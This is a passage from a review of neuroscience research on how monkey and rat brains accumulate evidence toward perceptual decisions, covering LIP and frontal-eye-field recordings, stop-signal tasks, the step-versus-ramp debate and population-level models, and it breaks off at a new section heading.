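In 1996, Shadlen and Newsome reported initial recordings from 47 LIP neurons in two monkeys. Their 2001 paper, *Neural Basis of a Perceptual Decision in the Parietal Cortex (Area LIP)*, reported on 104 neurons, also from two monkeys. The monkeys did the fixed-duration version of the task, with one target in the recorded neuron's response field.

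About 175 milliseconds after the dots appeared, the average LIP firing rate began to rise if the monkey was going to choose the target in the response field, and to fall if it was going to choose the other target. MT neurons respond within 40 to 80 milliseconds and then fire at a roughly constant rate, whereas the LIP rates for the two choices kept moving apart for as long as the monkey watched. Stronger motion made them separate faster and further. By the time of the eye movement, the rate no longer depended on the strength of the motion, only on the choice.

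Shadlen and Newsome measured how well a neuron predicted the choice by comparing spike counts from 250-millisecond windows. They calculated how often a count from a trial ending in a choice of the response-field target would exceed a count from a trial ending in the other choice. A neuron that predicted no better than chance would score 50%. The average score rose gradually while the dots were on, and rose sooner for stronger motion. By the end of the viewing period, one neuron predicted the choice almost perfectly, but most predicted it less well.

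Error trials help to separate the monkey's choice from the motion on the screen. One neuron had these average rates, in spikes per second, at 12.8% coherence:

| | Motion toward the response field | Motion away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Monkey chose the response-field target | 40.2 | 26.9 |
| Monkey chose the other target | 25.3 | 15.0 |

The choice and the motion affected this neuron by about the same amount. On errors the two influences opposed each other, so the neuron fired at almost the same rate whichever target the monkey was going to choose. An accumulator would show something similar, since the evidence behind an error tends to be weaker than that behind a correct choice. On the rare errors at 51.2% coherence, the average activity favoured the correct target while the dots were on, and the monkey then looked at the wrong one. A prediction of the choice from LIP activity during those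 trials would usually have been wrong. Shadlen and Newsome suspected that lapses of attention caused these errors.

Besides the evidence, the monkeys' expectations about how long the motion would last must have influenced the build-up. At first every trial had two seconds of motion. After the researchers introduced shorter trials, the neurons' activity before choices of the response-field target rose faster and higher, even when the dots were the same as before.

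### Reaction times and a common level

*Neural correlates and neural computations in posterior parietal cortex during perceptual decision-making* points out that the time course of these recordings is hard to interpret because the task did not reveal when the monkey had decided. Roitman and Shadlen recorded from 54 LIP neurons in two monkeys performing a reaction-time task, which removed much of this ambiguity.

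After the dots appeared, the average firing rate dipped briefly and recovered, regardless of the motion or the choice. After about 200 milliseconds, it began to depend on both. Before choices of the response-field target, the rate rose by 89 spikes per second each second at 51.2% coherence (correct choices only) and by 21 at 0% coherence.

Firing rates also climbed more steeply on trials with faster responses. Between 200 milliseconds after the dots appeared and 100 milliseconds before the saccade, the slope was 64 spikes per second per second on trials that lasted about 500 milliseconds and 26 on trials that lasted about 900. Multiplying each slope by the length of that interval gives a rise of 13 spikes per second for the fast trials and 15 for the slow ones. The monkeys therefore responded after a similar total rise, but it took three times as long on the slow trials. About 50 milliseconds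 before the eyes moved, the average rate reached 69 spikes per second regardless of coherence or reaction time.

Slope and reaction time were related even among trials of the same coherence, so the relationship cannot be only a result of strong motion separately causing a steep climb and a quick response. At 6.4% coherence, the slope was 53 on the faster half of the trials and 34 on the slower half. In three neurons, the difference in firing persisted when the researchers repeated exactly the same pattern of dots, so it did not come only from chance differences in the display.

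When the monkey chose the target outside the response field, the neurons' firing rates fell but did not reach a common level. This fits a race that ends when the neurons for the chosen target reach a bound. If a single signal had ended every decision at one of two fixed levels, the rates would have reached a common low level too.

Churchland, Kiani and Shadlen (2008) compared this two-choice task with a four-choice version. LIP neurons began accumulating evidence from a lower firing rate when there were four targets, but reached the same rate before the saccade in both versions. This larger increase would require more evidence, which makes sense when there are more wrong options. They also found that firing rose with elapsed time, as models with urgency predict. The same LIP firing rate can therefore reflect less evidence and more urgency late in a trial than early in it.

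### Evidence that comes after the decision

If LIP neurons accumulate evidence, a brief change in the motion should have a lasting effect on their firing. Alexander Huk and Shadlen tested this in 2005 by adding short pulses of motion while monkeys were deciding. The pulses influenced the monkeys' choices and reaction times, and affected LIP activity for up to 800 milliseconds. A neuron that responded only to the current motion would have returned to its earlier rate soon after the pulse. Nearly perfect accumulation that stopped once there was enough evidence could account for both the behaviour and the neural responses.

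Kiani, Hanks and Shadlen (2008), in *Bounded Integration in Parietal Cortex Underlies Decisions*, used pulses to test when monkeys stop using evidence in a task that makes them wait to respond. Two monkeys watched dots for 80 to 1,500 milliseconds. Their sensitivity improved as much as perfect accumulation would allow up to about 420 milliseconds. After that, extra viewing time helped less.

A leaky accumulator and a bound can both explain this, but a leak reduces the effect of early evidence, whereas a bound eliminates the effect of evidence that arrives after the decision. In 1,811 trials with 0% coherence and more than 700 milliseconds of dots, Kiani and colleagues found that early random fluctuations in the motion influenced the choice more than late ones, as expected with a bound.

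A further experiment with one monkey raised or lowered the coherence by 3.2 percentage points in 200-millisecond pulses. In trials with more than 700 milliseconds of dots, pulses biased the choice if they began within roughly the first 360 milliseconds. Later pulses had no detectable effect. This window was longer when the motion was weak, which counts against the idea that the monkey stopped watching after a fixed time.

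So the monkey may well have finished deliberating by late in a two-second display, when LIP neurons predict the choice best. But monkeys may commit at different times in different experiments. Most of Kiani and colleagues' displays were short, with an average of 330 milliseconds, so their monkeys had good reason to begin accumulating immediately. If the duration is predictable, an animal can safely start later.

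The 51 neurons that Kiani and colleagues recorded supported the same account. In trials with at most 200 milliseconds of dots, LIP activity rose more steeply before faster responses when the monkey could respond as soon as the dots disappeared. When it had to wait another 500 to 1,000 milliseconds, the slope no longer varied with reaction time, presumably because the monkey had finished deciding before the signal to move.

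### Evidence or eye movements

The climb in LIP activity might still be only a movement plan that forms faster when the motion is easy to see. Shadlen and Newsome found that small differences in the speed, timing or accuracy of the saccades did not explain the effect of motion strength. So and Shadlen (2022), in *Decision formation in parietal cortex transcends a fixed frame of reference*, made monkeys look at a neutral target before they reported their choice. The activity of a group of 90 neurons with a choice target in the response field still varied with motion strength, although the next saccade would go elsewhere.

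When the monkey looked away, those neurons stopped reflecting the decision and others began to reflect it, because LIP response fields move with the eyes. An experimenter who followed only the original neurons would have seen the preference vanish and then return, even though the population as a whole represented it throughout.

*A conflict between spatial selection and evidence accumulation in area LIP* reports a result that is harder to reconcile with accumulation. Two monkeys did an urgent version of the dot task, in which they had to start preparing a response before they knew which way the dots were moving. As they got more time to see the motion, their choices became more accurate, but the difference in LIP firing between the two targets became smaller. LIP activity can therefore become less informative about the choice even as accuracy improves. The slow version of the task may make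 LIP activity and choices look more closely linked than they generally are. Experiments that silence LIP can test whether choices depend on it at all.

### A threshold in the frontal eye field

In 1996, Doug Hanes and Jeffrey Schall looked for the bound closer to the movement, in FEF movement neurons, which become active before a saccade. They recorded from these neurons while monkeys made saccades to a target that had just appeared. Reaction times vary from trial to trial even in this simple task. This could be because activity climbs to a fixed threshold at a different rate on each trial, or because it climbs at the same rate to a threshold that varies.

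Hanes and Schall grouped the trials by reaction time and found that activity climbed faster before the fast saccades. Just before the eyes moved, it had reached about the same level in every group. This result supports a fixed threshold, which is often cited as the neural counterpart of the bound. But the monkeys had only one place to look and no difficult evidence to weigh, so the threshold might be part of launching the movement, after deliberation has ended.

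Braden Purcell, Schall and colleagues connected the two stages in 2010, using a task in which monkeys had to find a target among distractors. Visual neurons in the FEF gradually come to distinguish the target from the other items. The researchers fed these neurons' recorded activity into simulated accumulators, and required the output to match both the monkeys' reaction times and the activity of movement neurons.

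The models that did best had a gate, a constant amount of inhibition that the visual activity has to exceed before anything accumulates. With a gate of 20 spikes per second, for example, an input of 15 adds nothing and an input of 35 adds 15. Without a gate, an accumulator starts to climb as soon as the items appear, when the visual neurons are active but do not yet favour the target. With a gate, a movement neuron can be silent while other neurons are already selecting the target, so recording only from movement neurons would make deliberation seem to start late.

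The evidence for a fixed threshold weakened in 2012, when Richard Heitz and Schall reported results from monkeys trained to switch between fast and accurate responses on cue. Movement neurons fired faster at the time of the saccade when the monkeys were hurrying, which is the opposite of what should happen if caution means a higher bound. The cue also changed the activity of visual neurons, including their firing before the search display appeared.

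Heitz and Schall suggested that the threshold could still be fixed if it applied further downstream, to a process that adds up the movement neurons' spikes and slowly loses them again. For example, 60 spikes per second for 50 milliseconds delivers as many spikes as 30 per second for 100 milliseconds, so a lower rate for longer could trigger the same movement. If so, the firing rate of the recorded neurons does not directly show how close the monkey is to moving.

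*A neural mechanism of speed-accuracy tradeoff in macaque area LIP* reports a different result from the dot task, based on recordings from 70 neurons in two monkeys. Some recordings were made while the monkeys favoured speed and others while they favoured accuracy. Under time pressure, an urgency signal added to the neurons' firing, so it reached the same threshold with less evidence. Because the two conditions used different neurons, absolute firing rates are harder to compare than in Heitz and Schall's experiment, which recorded the same neurons in both.

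Good evidence thus supports a common final firing rate when the animal does one task in one way. However, this rate does not reliably indicate commitment when the instructions change, so an experimenter using it to detect the end of a decision would need to measure it again whenever the monkey's priorities changed.

### Cancelling a movement

Researchers use the stop-signal task to measure how late a movement can be cancelled. On most trials, a target appears and the monkey looks at it. On the rest, a stop signal follows the target after a short delay, and the monkey gets its reward only if it keeps its eyes still. The later the stop signal comes, the more often the monkey fails.

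A successful stop produces no visible response, so experimenters can't time it directly. In 1984 Gordon Logan and William Cowan addressed this by modeling each trial as a race. The target starts a go process, the stop signal starts a stop process, and the eyes move only if the go process finishes first. If the two processes are independent, the go process takes as long on stop trials as on trials without a stop signal.

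Suppose that half of a monkey's ordinary saccades begin within 250 milliseconds of the target's appearance, and that the monkey fails to stop half the time when the stop signal comes at 150 milliseconds. The go process must have won on the trials where it would have taken less than 250 milliseconds, so the stop process finished at about 250 milliseconds, which gives a stopping time of about 100 milliseconds. The race model also implies that saccades the monkey fails to stop should be faster than its average saccade, because only a quick go process can win, and experimenters generally find this.

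Monkeys need roughly 100 milliseconds to cancel a saccade. In 1998 Hanes, Patterson and Schall asked whether neurons in the frontal eye field (FEF) change their activity soon enough to cause the cancellation. They compared trials on which the monkey stopped with ordinary trials whose reaction times were slow enough for a stop signal to have worked. The activity of movement neurons rose in the same way at first on both kinds of trial, but on cancelled trials it fell before the stopping time was over. Fixation neurons, which help keep the gaze still, became more active within the same period. Purely visual neurons did not change in time to control the movement.

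These neurons inhibit one another, which seems to conflict with a race between independent processes. Leanne Boucher and colleagues resolved the conflict in 2007 with a simulated network of a go unit and a stop unit. The stop unit is inactive for most of the stopping time because the signal has not yet reached it. It then inhibits the go unit quickly and strongly. The units interact so briefly that their finishing times look almost independent.

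If the stopping time is 100 milliseconds, a stop signal that appears less than 100 milliseconds before the eyes would have moved is too late. The signal takes most of that time to reach the neurons, so the point of no return in the FEF itself comes later. Movement activity can rise much of the way to its usual final level and still fall back.

A monkey may commit to a choice before the last moment at which it can cancel the movement. In Kiani and colleagues' longest trials, the monkeys had stopped using new evidence hundreds of milliseconds before they moved, when a stop signal could presumably still have kept their eyes in place.

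### How steps average to a ramp

An average over many trials can climb smoothly even when the firing rate doesn't on any single trial, so the smooth climb in LIP may not reflect accumulation. Shadlen and Newsome raised this possibility themselves in 1996. Suppose a neuron fires at 20 spikes per second until some moment, then jumps to 40 and stays there. On five trials, the jump comes at 300, 400, 500, 600 and 700 milliseconds.

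| Time | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 | Trial 4 | Trial 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 ms | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 350 ms | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 24 |
| 450 ms | 40 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 28 |
| 550 ms | 40 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 32 |
| 650 ms | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 36 |
| 750 ms | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The average climbs steadily by 40 spikes per second each second, although the neuron never fires at any of the intermediate rates. Averaging over more trials would make the climb smoother. If stronger motion made the jumps come every 50 milliseconds instead of every 100, the average would climb twice as steeply, so a slope that increases with coherence does not prove gradual accumulation.

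Other averaged measures have the same weakness. A motion pulse that caused an early jump on a few extra trials would raise the average long afterwards, much as Huk and Shadlen observed. Kiani and colleagues found that the variability of firing across trials grew steadily from about 207 milliseconds, as expected if noise accumulates. Variance would also grow steadily if firing on each trial jumped once, with the jumps spread evenly over time. If half the trials jump up by 10 spikes per second and half jump down by 10, the variance is 100 times the fraction of trials that have jumped.

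Roitman and Shadlen could exclude a single jump in firing rate that occurred when the monkey made up its mind and immediately triggered the saccade. On trials with reaction times between 700 and 999 milliseconds, the average rate was already changing between 200 and 500 milliseconds, too early for such a jump. Jumps at varying times earlier in the trial remain possible. Researchers have since disputed whether LIP activity ramps or steps, and Steinemann and colleagues recorded many neurons at once to follow this activity on single trials.

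Averaging also hides changes of mind. Suppose 100 trials all end in a rightward choice. At one moment, a neuron is firing at 30 spikes per second on 90 of them, but at 10 spikes per second on the other 10, where the monkey still favours left. The average is 28, which could also come from a slightly weaker preference for right on every trial.

Selecting neurons beforehand makes the averages look even tidier. Kiani and colleagues screened 59 neurons and left out eight that lacked the usual dip or carried no information about the decision. In Shadlen and Newsome's larger sample, four of the 104 neurons did not reflect the choice until the dots had disappeared.

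Averages could show whether a neuron's firing tends to rise or fall before each choice, and how steeply it tends to climb before fast and slow responses. They were much less useful for predicting a particular response. Kiani and colleagues estimated the end of each trial's decision as the time when a neuron's firing first stayed above its typical waiting-period rate for 30 milliseconds. With brief displays at 0% coherence, the correlation between this estimate and the reaction time was 0.16, so the estimate accounted for less than 3% of the variation in reaction time.

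*A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* reports simultaneous recordings from LIP and the superior colliculus in two monkeys, where averaging over trials hid a difference between the areas. Their average activity looked similar, but on single trials LIP activity drifted up and down as in a diffusion model, while the colliculus fired in bursts.

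## Models of the hidden trajectory on single trials

Averages over many trials cannot show whether a neuron's firing rate climbs gradually or jumps within a trial. Over the past decade or so, researchers have tried to find out by fitting latent-variable models to the spikes from individual trials. In these models, an unseen quantity changes during the trial and sets the firing rate, and the neuron fires at random at that rate. Researchers propose rival rules for how the unseen quantity changes and calculate how probable the recorded spikes would be under each rule.

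### Comparing trajectories by likelihood

A model's likelihood is the probability of the data under that model. Suppose that in one model a neuron fires at 20 spikes per second for 200 milliseconds and then at 40 for another 200. In a second model, the rate climbs steadily from 20 to 40 over the same 400 milliseconds. In four windows of 100 milliseconds, the step model predicts averages of 2, 2, 4 and 4 spikes, and the ramp model 2.25, 2.75, 3.25 and 3.75. If the neuron fires 2, 2, 4 and 4 spikes, the step model's likelihood is only 1.24 times the ramp model's. But likelihoods multiply across trials, so a hundred trials like this one would favour the step model by more than two billion to one.

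In a real recording, the jump would come at a different and unknown time on each trial. The likelihood therefore has to take in every path the hidden quantity x could have followed:

P(spikes) = sum over all paths of P(path) × P(spikes, given that path)

A step model has few possible paths, one for each possible time and direction of the jump. A diffusion model has infinitely many, so researchers approximate the sum over them numerically.

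The same calculation gives an estimate of x on each trial, because some paths make that trial's spikes more probable than others. A model can therefore supply a decision variable without training on the animal's choices. However, the comparison only picks the best of the rules that the researchers included, and a good idea can lose if they model it poorly.

### Steps or ramps in LIP

Kenneth Latimer, Jonathan Pillow and colleagues compared two models of 40 LIP neurons in *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making* (2015). Monkeys watched moving dots and made a saccade half a second after the dots disappeared. Princeton University's lecture slides, *Why measure from the brain during decision-making?*, reproduce the researchers' description of the models.

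In the ramping model, the firing rate follows drift diffusion, with a different drift for each coherence, until it reaches an upper bound and stays there. In the stepping model, the neuron starts at an intermediate rate and jumps once, at a random time, to a high or low rate. The motion on the screen affects which jump is more likely and how soon it tends to happen. The researchers fitted both models to the spikes and the coherences, without using the monkeys' choices.

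The stepping model described about three-quarters of the neurons better, and the inferred steps carried more information about the choice than spike counts did. If these neurons do step, then on a single trial, all the information about the choice in a recording from one of them would appear at once instead of building up during deliberation.

Shadlen and colleagues replied in 2016 that steps did not fit other experiments on LIP. Reaction-time experiments had already ruled out a single step at the end of deliberation, though neurons might step at different moments during it. But in another task, monkeys saw a sequence of shapes, each providing a certain amount of evidence, and LIP firing changed by a graded amount after each shape. If neurons stepped, later shapes should have had less effect because more neurons would already have stepped, but the effect did not shrink.

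The critics also doubted that Latimer's monkeys had deliberated for long. Accuracy did not improve with viewing time, and two readings of the data gave average accumulation periods of about 70 and 310 milliseconds. If the shorter figure is right, most of the spikes came after the decision, when both sides would expect a steady high or low firing rate.

Zylberberg and Shadlen (2016), in *Cause for pause before leaping to conclusions about stepping*, traced much of the result to a flaw in the ramping model. The model had an upper bound on firing rate but let the rate fall all the way to zero. LIP neurons often settle at about 10 spikes per second when the monkey will choose the other target, presumably because the neurons for that target have reached their bound and ended the decision.

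A neuron firing at 10 spikes per second fires five spikes in half a second. A model whose rate has fallen to 0.1 spikes per second gives five spikes in that time a probability of about one in 400 million. The stepping model avoids this penalty because its low rate can be 10 spikes per second. The fitted ramping model could reduce the penalty only by distorting its fit to the rest of the trial. Its rates fell too slowly, and in simulations with the fitted values, more than a fifth of trials with strong motion away from the response field ended at the upper bound.

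Zylberberg and Shadlen tested this explanation on simulated neurons that followed diffusion exactly. The comparison correctly favoured diffusion in all but one data set. When they added a constant 10 spikes per second to the firing rates, the comparison strongly but wrongly favoured stepping.

The real neurons showed the same bias. In Latimer's data, diffusion better described five of the nine neurons with a fitted low rate below 2 spikes per second, but only four of the other 31. Latimer and colleagues had also analysed 16 neurons from Roitman and Shadlen's reaction-time experiment and classified 12 as stepping. When Zylberberg and Shadlen randomly removed spikes to reduce the low rates, the number better described by diffusion rose from four to eight, which still left half as stepping. Zylberberg and Shadlen altered the spikes and did not fix the ramping model, so they showed that the comparison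 was biased but not that the neurons diffuse.

In reply to the 2016 comment, Latimer and colleagues defended the narrow claim that stepping was the better statistical description of most of the spike trains they had analysed. Zylberberg and Shadlen said the reply did not address the missing lower stop. In 2019 David Zoltowski, Pillow and colleagues made the ramping model more flexible, including by allowing a lowest rate above zero, and it then described about as many neurons as the stepping model. Slides from Princeton University summarise this result as "It's both", but note that all of this work still used single neurons.

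Even if each neuron's firing rate changed in a single step, the population could represent a gradually changing preference, as long as the neurons stepped at different times. *Cortical circuit-based lossless neural integrator for perceptual decision-making* simulates a circuit in which individual neurons step while their combined activity ramps. A decoder reading the whole population could then track deliberation that can't be seen in any single neuron.

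### One signal from up to 203 neurons

Steinemann and colleagues recorded from 54 to 203 LIP neurons at once in eight sessions, while two monkeys performed a total of nearly 18,000 reaction-time trials with moving dots. They reduced each session's activity to a single signal and tested whether it changed over time as a diffusing decision variable should, rather than fitting rival trajectories to the spikes.

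They formed this signal in three ways. For the ramp signal, they weighted the neurons so that their summed activity came as close as possible to a straight line rising from 200 milliseconds after the dots appeared until 50 milliseconds before a leftward saccade. For the second signal, they used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum that captured the most variation in the neurons' average firing rates, which was 44%. The third and simplest signal was the average of the neurons that had the left target in their response fields, which made up 9 to 21% of each session's neurons.

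All three signals gave similar traces for the same trial. The average over trials rose smoothly, and rose faster when the leftward motion was stronger. On single trials the traces fluctuated, and traces from trials with the same motion gradually spread apart.

Diffusion predicts that the variance across trials grows in proportion to time as noise accumulates. It also predicts that values from the same trial are correlated, because the later total includes the earlier one. Without bounds, the correlation between an earlier time s and a later time t is √(s/t). It is 0.71 between 100 and 200 milliseconds and 0.82 between 200 and 300, so a 100-millisecond gap lowers the correlation less later in the trial.

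Steinemann and colleagues tested these predictions on 5,927 trials with a coherence of 0 or 3.2%, using the first 300 milliseconds of accumulation. The variance grew with time, though more slowly toward the end, as expected if a bound limits how high the signal can go and firing rates cannot fall below zero. The correlations closely followed the predicted pattern. For this comparison, they had to estimate how much of the variance came from sources other than diffusion, such as irregular spiking.

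A jump could produce both patterns too. Jumps spread evenly over time make the variance grow steadily, as they do for a single neuron. If the whole population's signal stayed at zero and then jumped up or down by a fixed amount, with jump times spread evenly, the correlation between two times would again be √(s/t). The wandering traces look more like diffusion than like single jumps, but irregular spiking would make any trace wander. Comparing the likelihood of the data under diffusion and under a jump shared by the whole population would be a more direct test.

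### How the signal relates to choice and reaction time

A decision variable should also account for differences between trials on which the monkey saw the same motion. Steinemann and colleagues examined this on trials with coherences of up to 6.4% and reaction times of at least 670 milliseconds. They sampled the signal between 200 and 550 milliseconds after the dots appeared, at least 120 milliseconds before any response.

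When the signal was higher, leftward choices were more likely and faster. Both relationships grew stronger over the period. Random weightings of the neurons gave signals with almost no relation to behaviour, and the original signal's relation to behaviour disappeared when the researchers paired neural activity with behaviour from other trials.

If the signal is a running total, a later value should contain whatever was useful in an earlier one. The researchers tested this with a mediation analysis, which measures how much of the early signal's relationship with behaviour remains once the later signal is known. For reaction time, they calculated:

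Mediation = 1 − (remaining correlation)² / (original correlation)²

For example, if the signal at 400 milliseconds had a correlation of −0.20 with reaction time, and this shrank to −0.05 after accounting for the signal at 550 milliseconds, mediation would be 1 − 0.05²/0.20², or about 94%. The comparison for choice was similar but used the signal's contribution to the log odds of a leftward choice.

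Mediation was statistically significant in 47 of 48 tests, which covered three signals, eight sessions, and both choice and reaction time. It was incomplete, meaning the early signal still carried some information about choice and reaction time that the later signal did not. This is expected when only a sample of the population is recorded, because the later signal is then a noisy estimate of the total. Simulated accumulators showed a similar degree of mediation when read through a similar number of noisy neurons.

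The researchers also trained a logistic decoder to predict the choice from spike counts in 50-millisecond windows. On held-out trials, it was about as accurate as a decoder applied to simulated decision variables from the race model they had fitted to the monkeys' behaviour. The simulated variables contained no spiking noise, so the accuracy of the decoder applied to them is a rough ceiling on how well anyone could predict the choice at each moment. If the model is right, recording more neurons would not improve early predictions much, because the choice still depended on later evidence and noise.

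A decoder trained at 450 milliseconds worked nearly as well at other times as decoders trained for those times. The signal grew as the decision developed, but the pattern of activity that distinguished left from right stayed much the same between 300 and 500 milliseconds. One fixed set of weights could therefore track what Peixoto and colleagues call the decision variable through this part of the trial.

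The researchers trained another decoder only on trials that ended in a leftward choice, to detect whether a saccade would occur within 150 milliseconds. When they used its signal to predict left or right on all trials, it did almost as well as the fixed choice decoder. This supports the idea that one quantity controls both what the monkey chooses and when it responds, as in a race to a bound.

A referee of Steinemann and colleagues' first version thought that reducing the population to one signal could hide much of its activity. The referee also found the agreement between signals somewhat circular, because the researchers had modelled the ramp signal on the known behaviour of neurons with a target in their response fields. In the revised paper, the researchers added the tests with random weights and mismatched trials, and estimated that the activity varied along about four dimensions. Non-linear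 decoders predicted the choice no better than linear ones. So LIP activity contains more than the decision variable, but the extra dimensions seem to help little in predicting the choice in this task.

The recordings also included 77 neurons that responded to the direction of the dots' motion. They began to distinguish left from right about 100 milliseconds before the neurons with a target in their response fields did. Their activity was weakly related to the choice, and this relationship did not grow over time. These neurons might supply the evidence that the others accumulate. The referee considered the sample too small to establish this, and the researchers agree that a causal test would require altering the activity of these neurons specifically.

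### A landscape in premotor cortex

Genkin, Shenoy and colleagues (2025), in *The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex*, let the data determine the rule of motion instead of choosing between steps and ramps beforehand. Two monkeys, T and O, looked at a still checkerboard of 225 red and green squares and reached for a target of the more common colour whenever they were ready. The researchers recorded from the dorsal premotor cortex (PMd), which prepares arm movements. They described the hidden decision variable x with this equation:

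dx/dt = −D dΦ(x)/dx + √(2D) ξ(t)

The potential Φ(x) is like the height of a landscape. The first term pushes x downhill, faster where the slope is steeper. The second term adds noise ξ(t) with strength D. The trial ends when x reaches −1 or +1, the boundaries for the two choices. If the landscape is a straight slope, the equation becomes ordinary drift diffusion. A valley holds x for a while, and a hill separates two regions where x tends to stay.

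Each neuron also has its own tuning curve, f(x), which gives its firing rate at every value of x. One neuron might fire steadily faster as x moves toward the right-hand choice. Another might fire most when x is near 0 and less as it approaches either boundary, so its average rate would rise and fall during the trial rather than ramp. Genkin and colleagues fitted the landscape, tuning curves, starting positions and noise together. To avoid overfitting, they fitted the model separately to two halves of the trials and kept only the level of detail at which the two fits matched.

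They first fitted each neuron alone. The neurons' tuning curves differed widely, but their landscapes were similar. For 102 of 117 neurons in monkey T and 66 of 67 in monkey O, the landscape had a single barrier at every difficulty. An almost straight slope led down from a starting point near the top to the correct choice, and the barrier stood between the starting point and the wrong choice. The landscapes for easier checkerboards had a steeper slope and a higher barrier.

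Genkin and colleagues then fitted neurons from the same session with one shared x. The shared model explained the spikes about as well as separate models did, and better in monkey T. In that monkey, predictions of a left-out neuron's spikes from the other neurons were also more accurate than predictions from its own average firing rate. In monkey O, this advantage was smaller and not statistically significant. The results suggest that PMd neurons with very different firing patterns follow the same decision variable.

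### Why errors have to cross the barrier

At the start of a trial, x lies on the side of the hill that slopes toward the correct choice. Without noise, it would always roll down to the correct boundary. It reaches the wrong boundary only if noise pushes it up the slope and over the top. Past the top, the downward slope helps move it toward the wrong boundary.

A simple landscape shows how this affects accuracy. Put the correct choice at +1, the wrong one at −1 and the start at 0. Let the ground rise by 1 from the start to a peak at −0.5, then fall by 1 to the wrong boundary. On the other side, it falls by 2 from the start to the correct boundary. For the equation above, the chance of an error is:

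P(error) = (integral of e^Φ from 0 to 1) / (integral of e^Φ from −1 to 1)

The error rate is 20%. Doubling all the heights makes both the barrier and the slope to the correct choice steeper, and the error rate drops to 7%. The monkeys also made fewer errors with the easier checkerboards.

In ordinary drift diffusion, errors also go against the average drift, but the slope runs uphill all the way to the wrong bound, so noise has to overcome it until the end. In the landscape that Genkin and colleagues found, a mistaken preference can sustain itself once it passes the top of the hill, even while the picture on the screen still favours the other answer. Attractor networks behave this way too, and Genkin and colleagues recovered the same kind of single-barrier landscape when they fitted their model to simulated spikes from Wang's attractor network.

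### Predicting choices without training on them

Genkin and colleagues fitted the model without using the monkeys' choices. To predict a choice, they found the most probable path of x on a new trial and noted which boundary it ended at. They measured balanced accuracy, which gives leftward and rightward choices equal weight even though errors are rare, so always predicting that the monkey chose correctly would score 50%.

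| Median balanced accuracy | Monkey T | Monkey O |
|---|---|---|
| Single-neuron models | 68.7% | 59.2% |
| Population models | 89.9% | 73.2% |

The population models outperformed a logistic decoder trained directly on the choices. This suggests that the hidden variable is related to the decision, since the models inferred it from the spikes alone. However, the decoder used spike counts only from the first half-second after the checkerboard appeared, whereas the models used activity up to the moment the hand moved. The models may therefore have had an advantage on slow decisions, because their data included the end of the decision.

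For the same reason, 89.9% does not measure early prediction. The model tracked x until the response, and its equations required x to reach a boundary at exactly that moment. If a monkey committed to a choice 200 milliseconds before moving, the model could not have identified that earlier time as the end of the decision.

Accurate prediction of the choice also did not depend on the barrier. When the researchers replaced the landscape and all the tuning curves with straight lines, median accuracy was 90.0% for monkey T and 67.0% for monkey O, and the drop in monkey O was not statistically significant. These simpler models explained the spikes less well in every session. The evidence for the barrier therefore comes from the details of the spike trains, since several quite different trajectories could have predicted which target the monkey would touch.

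### A moment of commitment in rats

A model can also allow an animal to commit to a choice before it responds. In *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions* (2025), Thomas Luo, Carlos Brody and colleagues looked for the moment of commitment in rats. The rats heard clicks from the left and right for about a second and had to go to the side with more clicks. Because the experimenters knew when every click occurred, they could work out which ones had influenced the choice.

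According to Princeton University's slides, incoming clicks should drive neural activity while an animal is accumulating evidence. After the animal commits to a choice, the activity should continue under its own dynamics, and further clicks should have no effect. Luo and colleagues recorded from hundreds of neurons in the rats' frontal cortex and striatum, a deep brain structure that helps select actions. They found that population activity first moved mainly in response to the clicks, then in a different direction, driven mainly by the network's own dynamics.

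A simplified model then estimated when the change happened on each trial. The times varied widely and had no fixed relation to the start of the clicks or to the response. Aligning the trials to these times showed that clicks influenced the choice before the estimated commitment but had almost no effect after it.

Kiani and colleagues had used motion pulses to show that monkeys stop using evidence before they respond, but only as an average over many trials. Luo and colleagues' method estimates when this happens on each trial, and they tested behaviourally whether evidence after that time still affected the choice. Without the test, a sharp change in neural activity might have reflected only movement preparation while the choice was still open. The method depends on evidence that arrives in separate, timed pieces, so it would be difficult to apply to a static checkerboard.

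### Area, task or model

The dispute over steps and ramps in single LIP neurons stems largely from the models. Latimer and colleagues and their critics disagreed about the same recordings, so a difference in brain area or task cannot explain the dispute. Adding a lower stop, or something that imitates one, was enough to change whether many neurons were classified as stepping or ramping. Zoltowski and colleagues' even split might mean that LIP contains both kinds of neuron, or that neither model describes them well. Genkin and colleagues suspect the latter, because both models assumed that a neuron's firing rate rises steadily with the hidden variable. When they dropped this assumption in PMd, most neurons followed the same kind of path.

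The difference between diffusion in LIP and a barrier in PMd is harder to explain, because the studies also differed in stimulus, response and analysis. Moving dots supply new, noisy evidence throughout the trial, so a monkey benefits from accumulating it for a long time. A checkerboard shows all its evidence at once, so any noise in the decision has to come from the monkey's eye movements, attention or neurons, and a network that settles quickly on one answer may lose less accuracy. PMd is also closer to motor output than LIP, and its activity might reflect a later stage at which the brain turns a graded preference into a single reach plan.

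But the two results may conflict less than they seem to. Over most of the distance from the start to the correct choice, Genkin and colleagues' landscape is nearly a straight slope, on which x drifts and diffuses as in the standard model. The two accounts differ mainly near the wrong choice, where the landscape keeps climbing under the diffusion account but falls under the attractor account. Steinemann and colleagues tested for diffusion in the first 300 milliseconds of accumulation, when few trials would have come near the wrong choice. Their tests could therefore have missed a barrier that mattered later, and they did not fit a landscape to look for one.

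Researchers could separate these explanations by fitting the same flexible model to both areas while a monkey judges moving dots and checkerboards in the same session. Error trials would be the most informative. In ordinary diffusion, evidence for the correct answer should pull x back at about the same rate at any distance from the wrong bound. With a barrier, the same evidence should have less and less effect as x approaches the top. Past the top, x should keep moving toward the wrong bound unless a strong new push brings it back.

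## Decoding the pending choice from recorded populations

A decoder can estimate the decision variable without assuming how it changes over time, as a latent-variable model must. If the estimate switches from favoring the left choice to favoring the right during a trial, the animal may have changed its mind.

Bollimunta, Totten and Ditterich (2012), in *Neural dynamics of choice*, looked for such swings in small groups of LIP neurons recorded together during perceptual decisions. Firing rates usually changed gradually within a trial, but on some trials the neurons were briefly in a state associated with one choice before moving to the state associated with the other. With only a few neurons, irregular spiking can look like such a switch, so later researchers recorded from many more.

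### Reversals in prefrontal cortex

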